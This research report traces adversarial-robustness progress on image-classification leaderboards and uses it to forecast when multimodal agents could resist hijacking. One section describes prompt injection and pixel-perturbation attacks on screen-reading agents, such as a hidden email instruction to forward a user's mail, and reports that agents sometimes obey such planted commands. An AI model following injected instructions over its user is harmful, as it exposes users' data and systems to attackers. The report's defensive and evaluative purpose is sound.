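# What the history of adversarial robustness progress predicts for securing multimodal agents

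## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and the hijacking of agents

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that looks the same to a person after the change, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to a category) now puts it in the wrong category, often with high confidence. Since 2014 researchers have tried to build classifiers that withstand such changes and have kept a detailed record of their results. The weakness matters more now that companies sell agents, which are AI models that look at a screen and then click, type and run commands for a user. Someone who controls part of what an agent sees may be able to control its actions.

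### The discovery and the linear explanation

Attacks on learning systems are older than today's neural networks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, cite work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) set off the research on images in December 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network output a wrong label of their choice, and found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labeled pictures of quite different things "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

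Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. With random noise about sixteen times as large, the classifier still got 51% of the digits right, though a person could hardly read them. Szegedy and colleagues also tested images made to fool one network on other networks. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, so an attacker can sometimes fool a model without having had access to it.

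*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation that caught on. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the total. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, all the changes push the total the same way. They move it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With ε = 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, each input adds only 0.00007 on average, but together they move the total by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out and the typical effect grows with the square root of n.

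Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack that works on linear models to work on deep networks too. They calculated once which direction to shift each pixel to raise the network's error, then shifted every pixel in that direction. A shift of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep classifier of the time, gave to a photograph of a panda. On MNIST, with a larger shift of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits.

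Later work suggests that linearity is not the full explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along the direction of the attack, where the theory predicts a straight line, and found more bends there than in a random direction. Later evidence better supports the part of the argument that rests on the number of inputs. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a common design for images, with random weights. They proved that a change of roughly 1/√d of the input's own size, where d is the number of input values, is usually enough to flip the answer. For the photograph above, that is about a quarter of one percent, up to a constant factor. One step of the ordinary search procedure finds the change. Their networks are untrained and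 the proof needs a fixed number of layers, so it does not establish the same result for models in use.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the developer makes new attacked images throughout training and teaches the network their correct labels. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this measures resistance to only one quick attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow, point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that nobody meant this attack as a test of security and that many defences stop it almost completely. Stronger attacks can still get through such defences.

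### What a robustness figure measures

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker might want any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, experiments often cannot refute the claims made about a defence.

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker to a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with a budget of 8/255 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and 4/255 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. Changes this small should not alter the correct label. Real attackers don't keep to this limit, and Carlini and colleagues defend the budget only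 as a minimum requirement. A classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, but passing the test doesn't show that it would withstand one.

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it. Most image research assumes white-box access because the strongest attacks give the most accurate measurement of robustness. Security engineers also have an old rule against relying on the secrecy of a design. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box attacker, but the reverse is not always true.

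Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under the worst change the budget allows:

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

N is the number of test images, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, δ is a change within the budget and f gives the classifier's answer. The bracket is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image scores 1 only if no allowed change makes the classifier wrong.

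Nobody can try every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method stays practical as networks grow. Researchers therefore approach the figure from two sides:

- They run attacks and count the images that survive. A stronger attack might have fooled some of the survivors, so the measured value is an upper bound.
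- They prove, image by image, that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. Such a proof is a certificate. An image without one may be safe all the same, so certified accuracy is a lower bound.

Suppose a classifier gets 40 of 100 images wrong under attack, and certificates prove it robust on 35 of the others. Its true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. In practice the gap can be wide, because certificates often severely understate robustness, especially when the developers did not train the network with proof in mind. Carlini and colleagues also note that a certificate covers only the specific images in the test, not the next image a user supplies.

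The upper bound is only as good as the attack used to measure it. A static test runs a fixed set of known attacks on every model. An adaptive attack, in the sense of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), is designed after the defence is complete, uses everything the attacker knows about it and is limited only by the threat model. The difference is large because most attacks on images follow the gradient, the calculation that shows which way to move each pixel. A defence can spoil the gradient so that standard attacks fail, even though the harmful inputs still exist. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the group concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

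### From wrong labels to wrong actions

A vision-language agent takes in images and text and acts through tools, a browser or a whole computer. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes how this works for Claude, the company's AI model. A user asks for something, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The software around the model captures the screen and sends the image to the model, which replies with an action, such as a left click at certain pixel coordinates or text to type. The software performs the action and returns the result, often a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model's reply contains no further action.

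*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one step of this cycle as three functions. The model turns the screenshot, the task and the history into text, a parser turns the text into an action, and the action changes the state of the computer. An attack has to get through all three to have any effect in the world. An image classifier has only the first function, and its mistakes produce only a wrong label.

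Prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of a browser agent, gives the example of a user who asks for draft replies to emails. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. If the agent forwards them, the attacker has hijacked it, which means making it carry out an action the attacker chose. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

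An attacker can hijack an agent through its visual input in two ways. The simpler is to put readable text on the screen. The 1,083 test cases in *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) include forged system dialogs on a desktop, fake alerts on a phone and instructions planted in résumés. The other is to alter pixels, a method that descends directly from the work of 2013. The attacker computes a pattern that contains no readable instruction but makes the model output a particular command. Liu and colleagues placed such patterns in one region of a web page and changed each pixel value by at most about 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 budget. They computed each pattern with full access to the model they were attacking.

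The measurements from image classification transfer fairly well to attacks that alter pixels, where the attacker still has a perturbation budget and follows a gradient. They transfer badly to attacks that use readable text, because no ε limits what someone can write on a web page. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models, including prompt injection, are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images, a problem on which a decade of work had already brought only slow progress. Their point about definitions applies less to hijacks than to attacks that draw "harmful" text out of a model, because a program can check whether an email was sent or a file deleted, while deciding whether text is harmful requires judgement.

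The usual measure for agents is the attack success rate, which can be counted per attempt, as the share of all attempts that succeed, or per scenario, as the share of test situations in which at least one of a set number of attempts succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. For the July 2026 system card of Claude Opus 5, a safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Against the earlier Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning on and without safeguards (the filters that inspect what a model reads or block what it does), 7.14% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios.

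If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 7.14% and k = 200, that is practically certain, so at least one attempt should have succeeded in each of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all of the successes, about 200, occurred in seven scenarios, and every attempt in the other seven failed. An agent's weakness can thus be concentrated in particular situations, and an attacker who can try several of them, or the same one many times, will care more about the success rate in each scenario than about the average across all attempts.

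Either rate is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve, just as testing against particular attacks gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Developers also differ in which attacks they count. Anthropic's August browser results exclude attacks that never reached the model, since an agent may complete its task without opening the malicious page. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

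### The forecasting question

In 2026, opinions differed widely on how close a solution was. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic, with its strongest safeguards on, found no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. The same article cited OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Forecasters have to use such evidence to estimate when someone could deploy an agent that reads screens and images and that attackers can't hijack through what it sees.

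Extrapolating from past robustness results has failed before. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, gives an example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. In 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising roughly linearly, and that trend would have taken it to something like 90% by the time of his talk four years later. Progress levelled off well short of that.

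A forecast can draw on three records from image classification. Leaderboards such as RobustBench show how fast the best measured robust accuracy rose. The history of broken defences indicates how likely a published figure is to survive a determined attacker. Certificates show how much robustness researchers could prove. Developers reported much faster gains for agents in 2025 and 2026, but over a much shorter period, so any predicted date for securing agents depends heavily on how much weight the forecaster gives those gains.

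## How fast robust accuracy has risen on image leaderboards

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels 94.78% of the test photographs correctly, but none of them when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best classifier in the October 2024 edition of the RobustBench list, which Croce and colleagues maintain, gets 73.71% right under the same limit. Every record-holder up to that point used some form of adversarial training.

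### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in June 2017, as a maximum nested inside a minimum. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

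θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is 8/255. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. The formula uses the loss instead of a count of right and wrong answers because a tiny shift in one pixel usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count can't be used to choose the direction of the next change.

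Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. Bartoldson and colleagues follow a recipe that is common on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Calculate for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
3. Trim any total change that now exceeds 8/255.
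4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the images have moved ten times.
5. Adjust the weights so that the loss on the altered images falls, then take the next batch.

Each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 in either direction, so ten moves of 2/255 are enough to cross the full range of 16/255. Goodfellow and colleagues had used one large move in 2014, but several small ones produce more harmful changes because the most harmful direction shifts as the image changes. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the ten-move version takes about nine times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

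Zhang and colleagues introduced the main refinement, TRADES, in January 2019. One part of its loss penalises mistakes on unaltered images, the other penalises any difference between the network's output before and after the attack, and a weight β sets the balance. Developers normally increase β to raise robust accuracy, accepting some loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), but this doesn't always work. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, one network's clean accuracy fell by about two points and its robust accuracy also fell slightly.

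### How RobustBench tests a classifier

RobustBench fixes the perturbation budget and the attack so that results from different years are comparable. The standard attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because researchers kept overrating their own defences. Most researchers tested with the same kind of multi-step attack they used in training, and Croce and Hein found two weaknesses in that attack.

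One problem was the fixed step size, which researchers had to choose by hand and often chose badly. AutoAttack begins with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

The other weakness was the usual loss function, cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives the correct label a score of 10 and the next two labels 6 and 2. Cross-entropy turns these scores into probabilities, giving the correct label about 98%. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the network's decisions, but the probability rounds to 100% and the gradient to zero. Without a gradient to follow, the attack fails and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the correct label's lead over the runner-up, divided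 by the gap between the first and third scores. This ratio is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

Across 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest common version of the old attack. It fell to 48.53% with the automatic steps and the new loss, on the same networks and with the same number of steps.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far:

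- the improved multi-step attack with cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack with the new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn (on CIFAR-10, all of them);
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack with up to 5,000 tries per image.

Square Attack also helps detect problems with gradients. White-box attacks should do better than black-box ones, so if Square Attack, which is black-box, breaks many images that the gradient attacks could not, something is probably wrong with the gradients. The software prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

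Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

A standard attack works only on defences of a fairly standard kind, and Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three types from the board:

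- Classifiers whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for instance because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on these, and the alternatives are weaker or need tailoring to each defence.
- Classifiers that make random choices while they run. Their answer to the same image can vary, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and the noise hampers most attacks.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before they answer. Calculating gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or extremely expensive.

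In their experience, defences of these types that lack a mathematical guarantee often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and have offered to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test. The leaderboard's trend therefore describes deterministic networks with usable gradients, most of them adversarially trained.

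The maintainers also ask for a public paper and a copy of the network, and they run AutoAttack themselves. If another attack lowers accuracy further, they publish that result beside AutoAttack's as the best known robust accuracy.

### The records since 2017

The table gives the main records on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Each classifier is named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, and the date is when that paper first appeared. The accuracies come from the list that Croce and colleagues maintain and from an early-2024 copy of the leaderboard. Carlini used that copy as a test question for a language model in *Initial Query*. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, 16 times the basic width, and 267 million weights.

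| Date | Classifier | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Points lost to the attack | WideResNet size | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Madry | 44.04% | 87.14% | 43.10 | 34-10 | none |
| January 2019 | Zhang (TRADES) | 53.08% | 84.92% | 31.84 | 34-10 | none |
| May 2019 | Carmon | 59.53% | 89.69% | 30.16 | 28-10 | real |
| October 2020 | Gowal | 65.87% | 91.10% | 25.23 | 70-16 | real |
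| March 2021 | Rebuffi | 66.56% | 92.23% | 25.67 | 70-16 | real |
| February 2023 | Wang | 70.69% | 93.25% | 22.56 | 70-16 | 50 million generated |
| August 2023 | Peng | 71.07% | 93.27% | 22.20 | 70-16, modified | 50 million generated |
| April 2024 | Bartoldson | 73.71% | 93.68% | 19.97 | 94-16 | 300 million generated |

A few short-lived records came between these, such as 60.04% in April 2020. AutoAttack came out in March 2020, so the 2017 and 2019 figures are later measurements of older networks. This helps the comparison because the older networks were tested with the same attack as the newer ones.

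The leaderboard has hardly changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined it in July 2026 and found 98 robust classifiers in this category, none newer than 2024. It names a different leader, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, which uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies classifiers after training. The October 2024 list ranks classifiers by their best known robust accuracy, which is 73.10% for the same network, so Bartoldson's 73.71% remains the record.

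In early 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a higher figure, 74.97% under AutoAttack, that is not on the leaderboard. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The absence of new entries since 2024 therefore reflects how often people submit to RobustBench at least as much as it reflects the state of research.

The pace of improvement fell sharply after 2020. In points per year:

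- June 2017 to October 2020: (65.87 − 44.04) / 3.33 years = 6.5 points a year
- October 2020 to April 2024: (73.71 − 65.87) / 3.5 years = 2.2 points a year

Some slowing in points is inevitable as accuracy approaches 100%, so the error rate gives a fairer comparison. If the error falls from e₀ to e₁ in t years at a steady proportional rate, it halves every t × ln 2 / ln(e₀/e₁) years. The error was 55.96% in June 2017, 34.13% in October 2020 and 26.29% in April 2024, which gives:

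- June 2017 to October 2020: 3.33 × 0.693 / ln(55.96/34.13) = 4.7 years to halve
- October 2020 to April 2024: 3.5 × 0.693 / ln(34.13/26.29) = 9.3 years to halve

Measured by how long the error takes to halve, progress also slowed to half its earlier speed. If the error had kept halving every 4.7 years, record robust accuracy would have been close to 80% in April 2024. Including Wu and colleagues' result changes little. From October 2020 to early 2025, robust accuracy rose by about 2.1 points a year, and the error fell at a rate that would halve it in a little under ten years.

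October 2020 is a somewhat arbitrary place to divide the record because it comes right after a large jump. Progress also slows if the record is divided at Carmon's result in May 2019, from 8.1 points a year before to 2.9 after. The exact rates depend on the dividing date because the record rises in steps. Carmon's classifier raised it 6.45 points above TRADES within four months, while the 23 months between Rebuffi and Wang added 4.13.

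The smallest gains may be noise. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a score of 74% is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, and Peng's lead over Wang amounts to only 38 images. Both networks were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but differences this small are not good evidence of a trend.

Part of the rise in robust accuracy comes from better clean accuracy, because an image counts towards the robust figure only if the classifier also gets it right unaltered. From Madry's model to Bartoldson's, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points, while the accuracy lost to the attack fell by 23 points. In the latest step, Wu and colleagues' transformer loses 20.79 points to the attack, slightly more than Bartoldson's model does, so its lead in robust accuracy comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy of 95.76%.

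Robust classifiers still make more mistakes on unattacked images than other classifiers do. Bunzel puts the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 classifier at 99.5%, and the 98 robust ones average 12 points less. They average 7.6 points less than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

Robustness within the budget also does not carry over to every other kind of change. In one demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of heavily fogged photographs, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does help on average across many sorts of blur, noise and weather.

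Robust accuracy rose later on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The best robust accuracy on the leaderboard went from 29.22% in October 2019 to 38.14% in July 2020, 47.60% in September 2022 and 59.56% in February 2023. That is about 9 points a year, with the error halving every 4.1 years. Much of this gain was probably catching up, since the leaderboard had only six ImageNet entries in 2021, against 63 for CIFAR-10. The next record, in December 2023, was 59.68%, an improvement of six images out of the 5,000 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Bunzel's figure of 62.12% for the current leader is again an AutoAttack score for MeanSparse, which is at 58.92% on the October 2024 leaderboard.

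### Where the gains came from

The board contains many pairs of classifiers that differ mainly in one respect, and these allow a rough division of the credit.

New training ideas mattered most at the start. Madry's and Zhang's classifiers both use a WideResNet-34-10 trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, yet Zhang's scores 9 points higher. Gains from new training ideas then slowed. With the same network and training images, the best result on the leaderboard rose to 56.17% in April 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. A change in network design also added little, with Peng's modified WideResNet scoring 0.38 points higher than Wang's.

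The next large gain came when Carmon trained a classifier on extra images that nobody had labelled by hand. Gowal and colleagues later scored 65.87% with extra images and 57.14% when they trained the same large network without them. Without the extra images, their record of October 2020 would have fallen short of Carmon's from the previous year.

Real photographs that resemble the test set are scarce, so researchers turned to artificial ones. A diffusion model, which learns from existing images to turn random noise into similar new ones, can produce them by the million. Their quality has mattered more than their number. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million images from a 2021 generator, and in 2023 it reached 67.31% with 20 million from a better generator. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of generated images by changing only the mixture of real and generated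 ones. Their network reached 56.85% without generated images, under a 40-step attack that is a little weaker than AutoAttack. It reached 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one, and 73.56% with generated images alone.

Larger networks help mainly when there is enough data to train them. In Gowal's experiments with extra photographs, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a 70-16 added 3.1 points. Without them, going from a 34-20 to a 70-16 added only 0.3. Size also has diminishing returns. Rebuffi's 70-16, trained with a million generated images, scored 64.20%, and a 106-16 trained the same way scored 64.58%.

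Longer training has produced much of the most recent progress. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer scored 72.17% after 2,000 rounds of training and 74.97% after 10,000. Bartoldson's record took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train on photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. Better planning can avoid some of this computation. Bartoldson and colleagues matched Wang's result with 20% less training computation and a network that needed 70% less computation to run. Their more important finding was that scale alone will not close the remaining gap, which may help explain why the gains slowed.

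These contributions do not simply add up, because large networks, long training and extra images depend on each other. Still, much of the progress appears to rely on extra images. In Carlini's copy of the board, the best classifier that used no extra images of any kind scored 58.09%. The record is 15.6 points higher, a gap equal to more than half of the total rise of 29.7 points since 2017. Extending the trend therefore assumes that better images and more computation will remain available, as well as new ideas.

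### How reliable the figures are

AutoAttack's figures have been reliable for plain adversarially trained networks. Several research groups tested their own classifiers with AutoAttack plus another strong attack, and the extra attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. Researchers have often attacked Madry's network since 2017, and in 2021 Croce and colleagues found that the best attack on it lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points more than the second-best.

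Defences that add unusual components have fared worse. One from October 2021 attached a neural ODE to Rebuffi's record-holding network. A neural ODE passes its input through a differential equation, and this one was designed to return to a stable point after a disturbance. The combined network's robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but it fell to 64.20% when the network was tested on adversarial images computed on Rebuffi's original network. That is lower than the original network's own robust accuracy of 66.56%.

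An error of this size can badly distort a forecast. At 71.28%, the neural ODE defence would have beaten the record at the time by 4.7 points and held first place until April 2024. A forecaster would have seen rapid progress up to 2021 and then none for two and a half years. The 7.1-point correction equals about three years of progress at the later rate.

Another correction concerns k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which signals are kept, so the gradient becomes a poor guide for an attack. The defence's developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. An adaptive attack on a related network reduced its accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack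 exposed most of the exaggeration, but its figure was still two and a half times the one Croce and colleagues obtained.

The warning system worked for both the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all entries. They are the only ones in Carlini's copy of the board marked as having a potentially unreliable evaluation, although many older entries are not marked either way.

MeanSparse shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. It suppresses small variations in the signals inside a trained network, and it appeared to improve the best classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when tested with AutoAttack. The October 2024 list includes six MeanSparse classifiers and the networks they modify. All six have lower robust accuracy than the original networks, by 0.26 to 2.13 points. On this evidence the method does not improve robustness, but Bunzel's 2026 ranking, which uses only AutoAttack scores, ranks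 it first in all four categories he studied.

Even the corrected figures are upper bounds, because better attacks could lower the whole series. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes a newer attack that succeeds more often than AutoAttack on most of the robust classifiers tested, using about 1/38 as many forward passes. Such attacks would change the rates of improvement only if they lowered some years' records more than others. The classifiers most exposed to a larger drop are those whose gains depend on something other than adversarial training, and none of the eight records in the table comes from such a classifier.

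## Why the gains slowed

Any forecast depends on why progress slowed after 2020. If researchers reached the limits of their methods or of the test, forecasts should extrapolate the slower rate. If they mostly moved on to other problems, progress could speed up again when they return.

### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the record-holding networks were too small. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They used seven generator settings to vary image quality, which they measured by FID, a score of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. A perfect match scores 0, and their best generator scored 1.65. The networks trained on nearly every image only once, so the results show the effect of additional images.

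They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. For perfect images, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. These values come from 40 training runs on the best images. Runs on three other image sets showed how quality changes B and E, and the formula then predicted the losses on two sets not used in the fit. A linear equation converts loss to robust accuracy: robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

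The exponents are small, so scale helps slowly. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training cost grows with the product of the two, so halving both takes roughly 370 times the computation. The published constants give these predictions for the best split between weights and images:

| Training operations | Robust accuracy, best existing generator | Robust accuracy, perfect images |
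|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (about the 2024 record) | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The accuracies are for a 40-step attack, which gives results about one point higher than AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect images, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. By their formula, the network would have about three trillion weights and train on about 45 trillion images.

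The 10³⁰ estimate is fragile. It extends the curve about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, into a region where the curve is almost flat. Accepting 87% instead of 89% would reduce the computation needed a thousandfold. A second formula, which fitted the same experiments about as well, has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48. Under that formula the limit is 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 89%.

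The curve also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer that beat the 2024 record by 1.26 points using a sixth as many distinct images, which were also of slightly lower quality. A smaller version narrowly beat a WideResNet-70-16 while using a third as many weights and just over half as much computation per image. The estimate is therefore best read as what scaling up the methods of 2024 would require. By that estimate, scale alone is a very poor route to human-level robustness, but the estimate is little guide to what a better method would require.

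### The human ceiling

The predicted limit of 90% could result from a flaw in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues compared it with human performance. Their record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled those attacked images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

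The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average. Their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46% if they also labelled correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right. In some of the images they missed, the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition. In others it had changed the object into a different one, such as a horse into a dog.

The group called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. The labellers' error rate was higher, at 9.5%, partly because some of these small photographs are hard to read even when unaltered. Accuracy on the unaltered versions was about 25% higher but still well short of perfect, and that shortfall accounts for three or four points of the error.

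The sample was only three colleagues, and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people. Images optimised to fool people would presumably succeed more often, so the 90.46% figure may overstate human robustness to such attacks.

The 90% figure is not a mathematical limit either. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that even the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while the attacker can change each value by at most 0.031. An attacked horse that looks like a dog is therefore still much closer to the original horse than to any real dog in the dataset. A classifier that knew where each class lay could label every attacked image correctly. People can't do this, and nobody has trained a network that does.

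The 2024 record is 26 points short of 100% but about 17 points short of human accuracy. The gap to people is nearly the same when the invalid images are left out, with the network at 79.49% and people at 96.46%. A forecaster who waits for 99% on this benchmark may be waiting for classifiers to match labels that no longer fit the images.

However, the ceiling explains little of the slowdown. If the maximum score is 90%, the gap to it halved every 3.6 years up to October 2020 and every 6.2 years from then to April 2024. Progress still slowed by a factor of 1.7, compared with 2 if the maximum is 100%.

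### The need for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. Their simplest case has two classes of points with d coordinates, one scattered around a point θ and the other around −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, about d^¼.

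One labelled example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy because the learner can use it as the weights, and the noise mostly cancels across the coordinates. But an attacker can make the noise add up. If the learner averages n examples, the noise left in each weight is about d^¼/√n, so shifting every coordinate by ε moves the total by about ε × d × d^¼/√n. The true signal contributes about d, which is larger than this shift only when n is larger than about ε²√d, up to a constant factor. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows with √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

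The result depends on the shape of the data, and real photographs do not form two round clouds of points. When every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why early defences did so well on them.

CIFAR-10 looks more like the hard case. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified almost every attacked training image but only 47% of attacked test images, so it could fit the data but failed to generalise. Yang and colleagues found gaps of 43 to 50 points between training and test accuracy under attack when they used adversarial training and TRADES. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, cut one gap from 43 points to 26 but raised accuracy under attack by less than four points.

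Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. Each input is a string of random +1s and −1s, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every possible string. One extra coordinate encodes the label as a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can use that coordinate to be right every time, but an attacker can erase it. The classifier must then rely on the string, and because the rule is arbitrary, it has to learn each string's label separately. With just 22 random coordinates there are 4.2 million possible strings, so training on 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, leaves robust accuracy below 51%.

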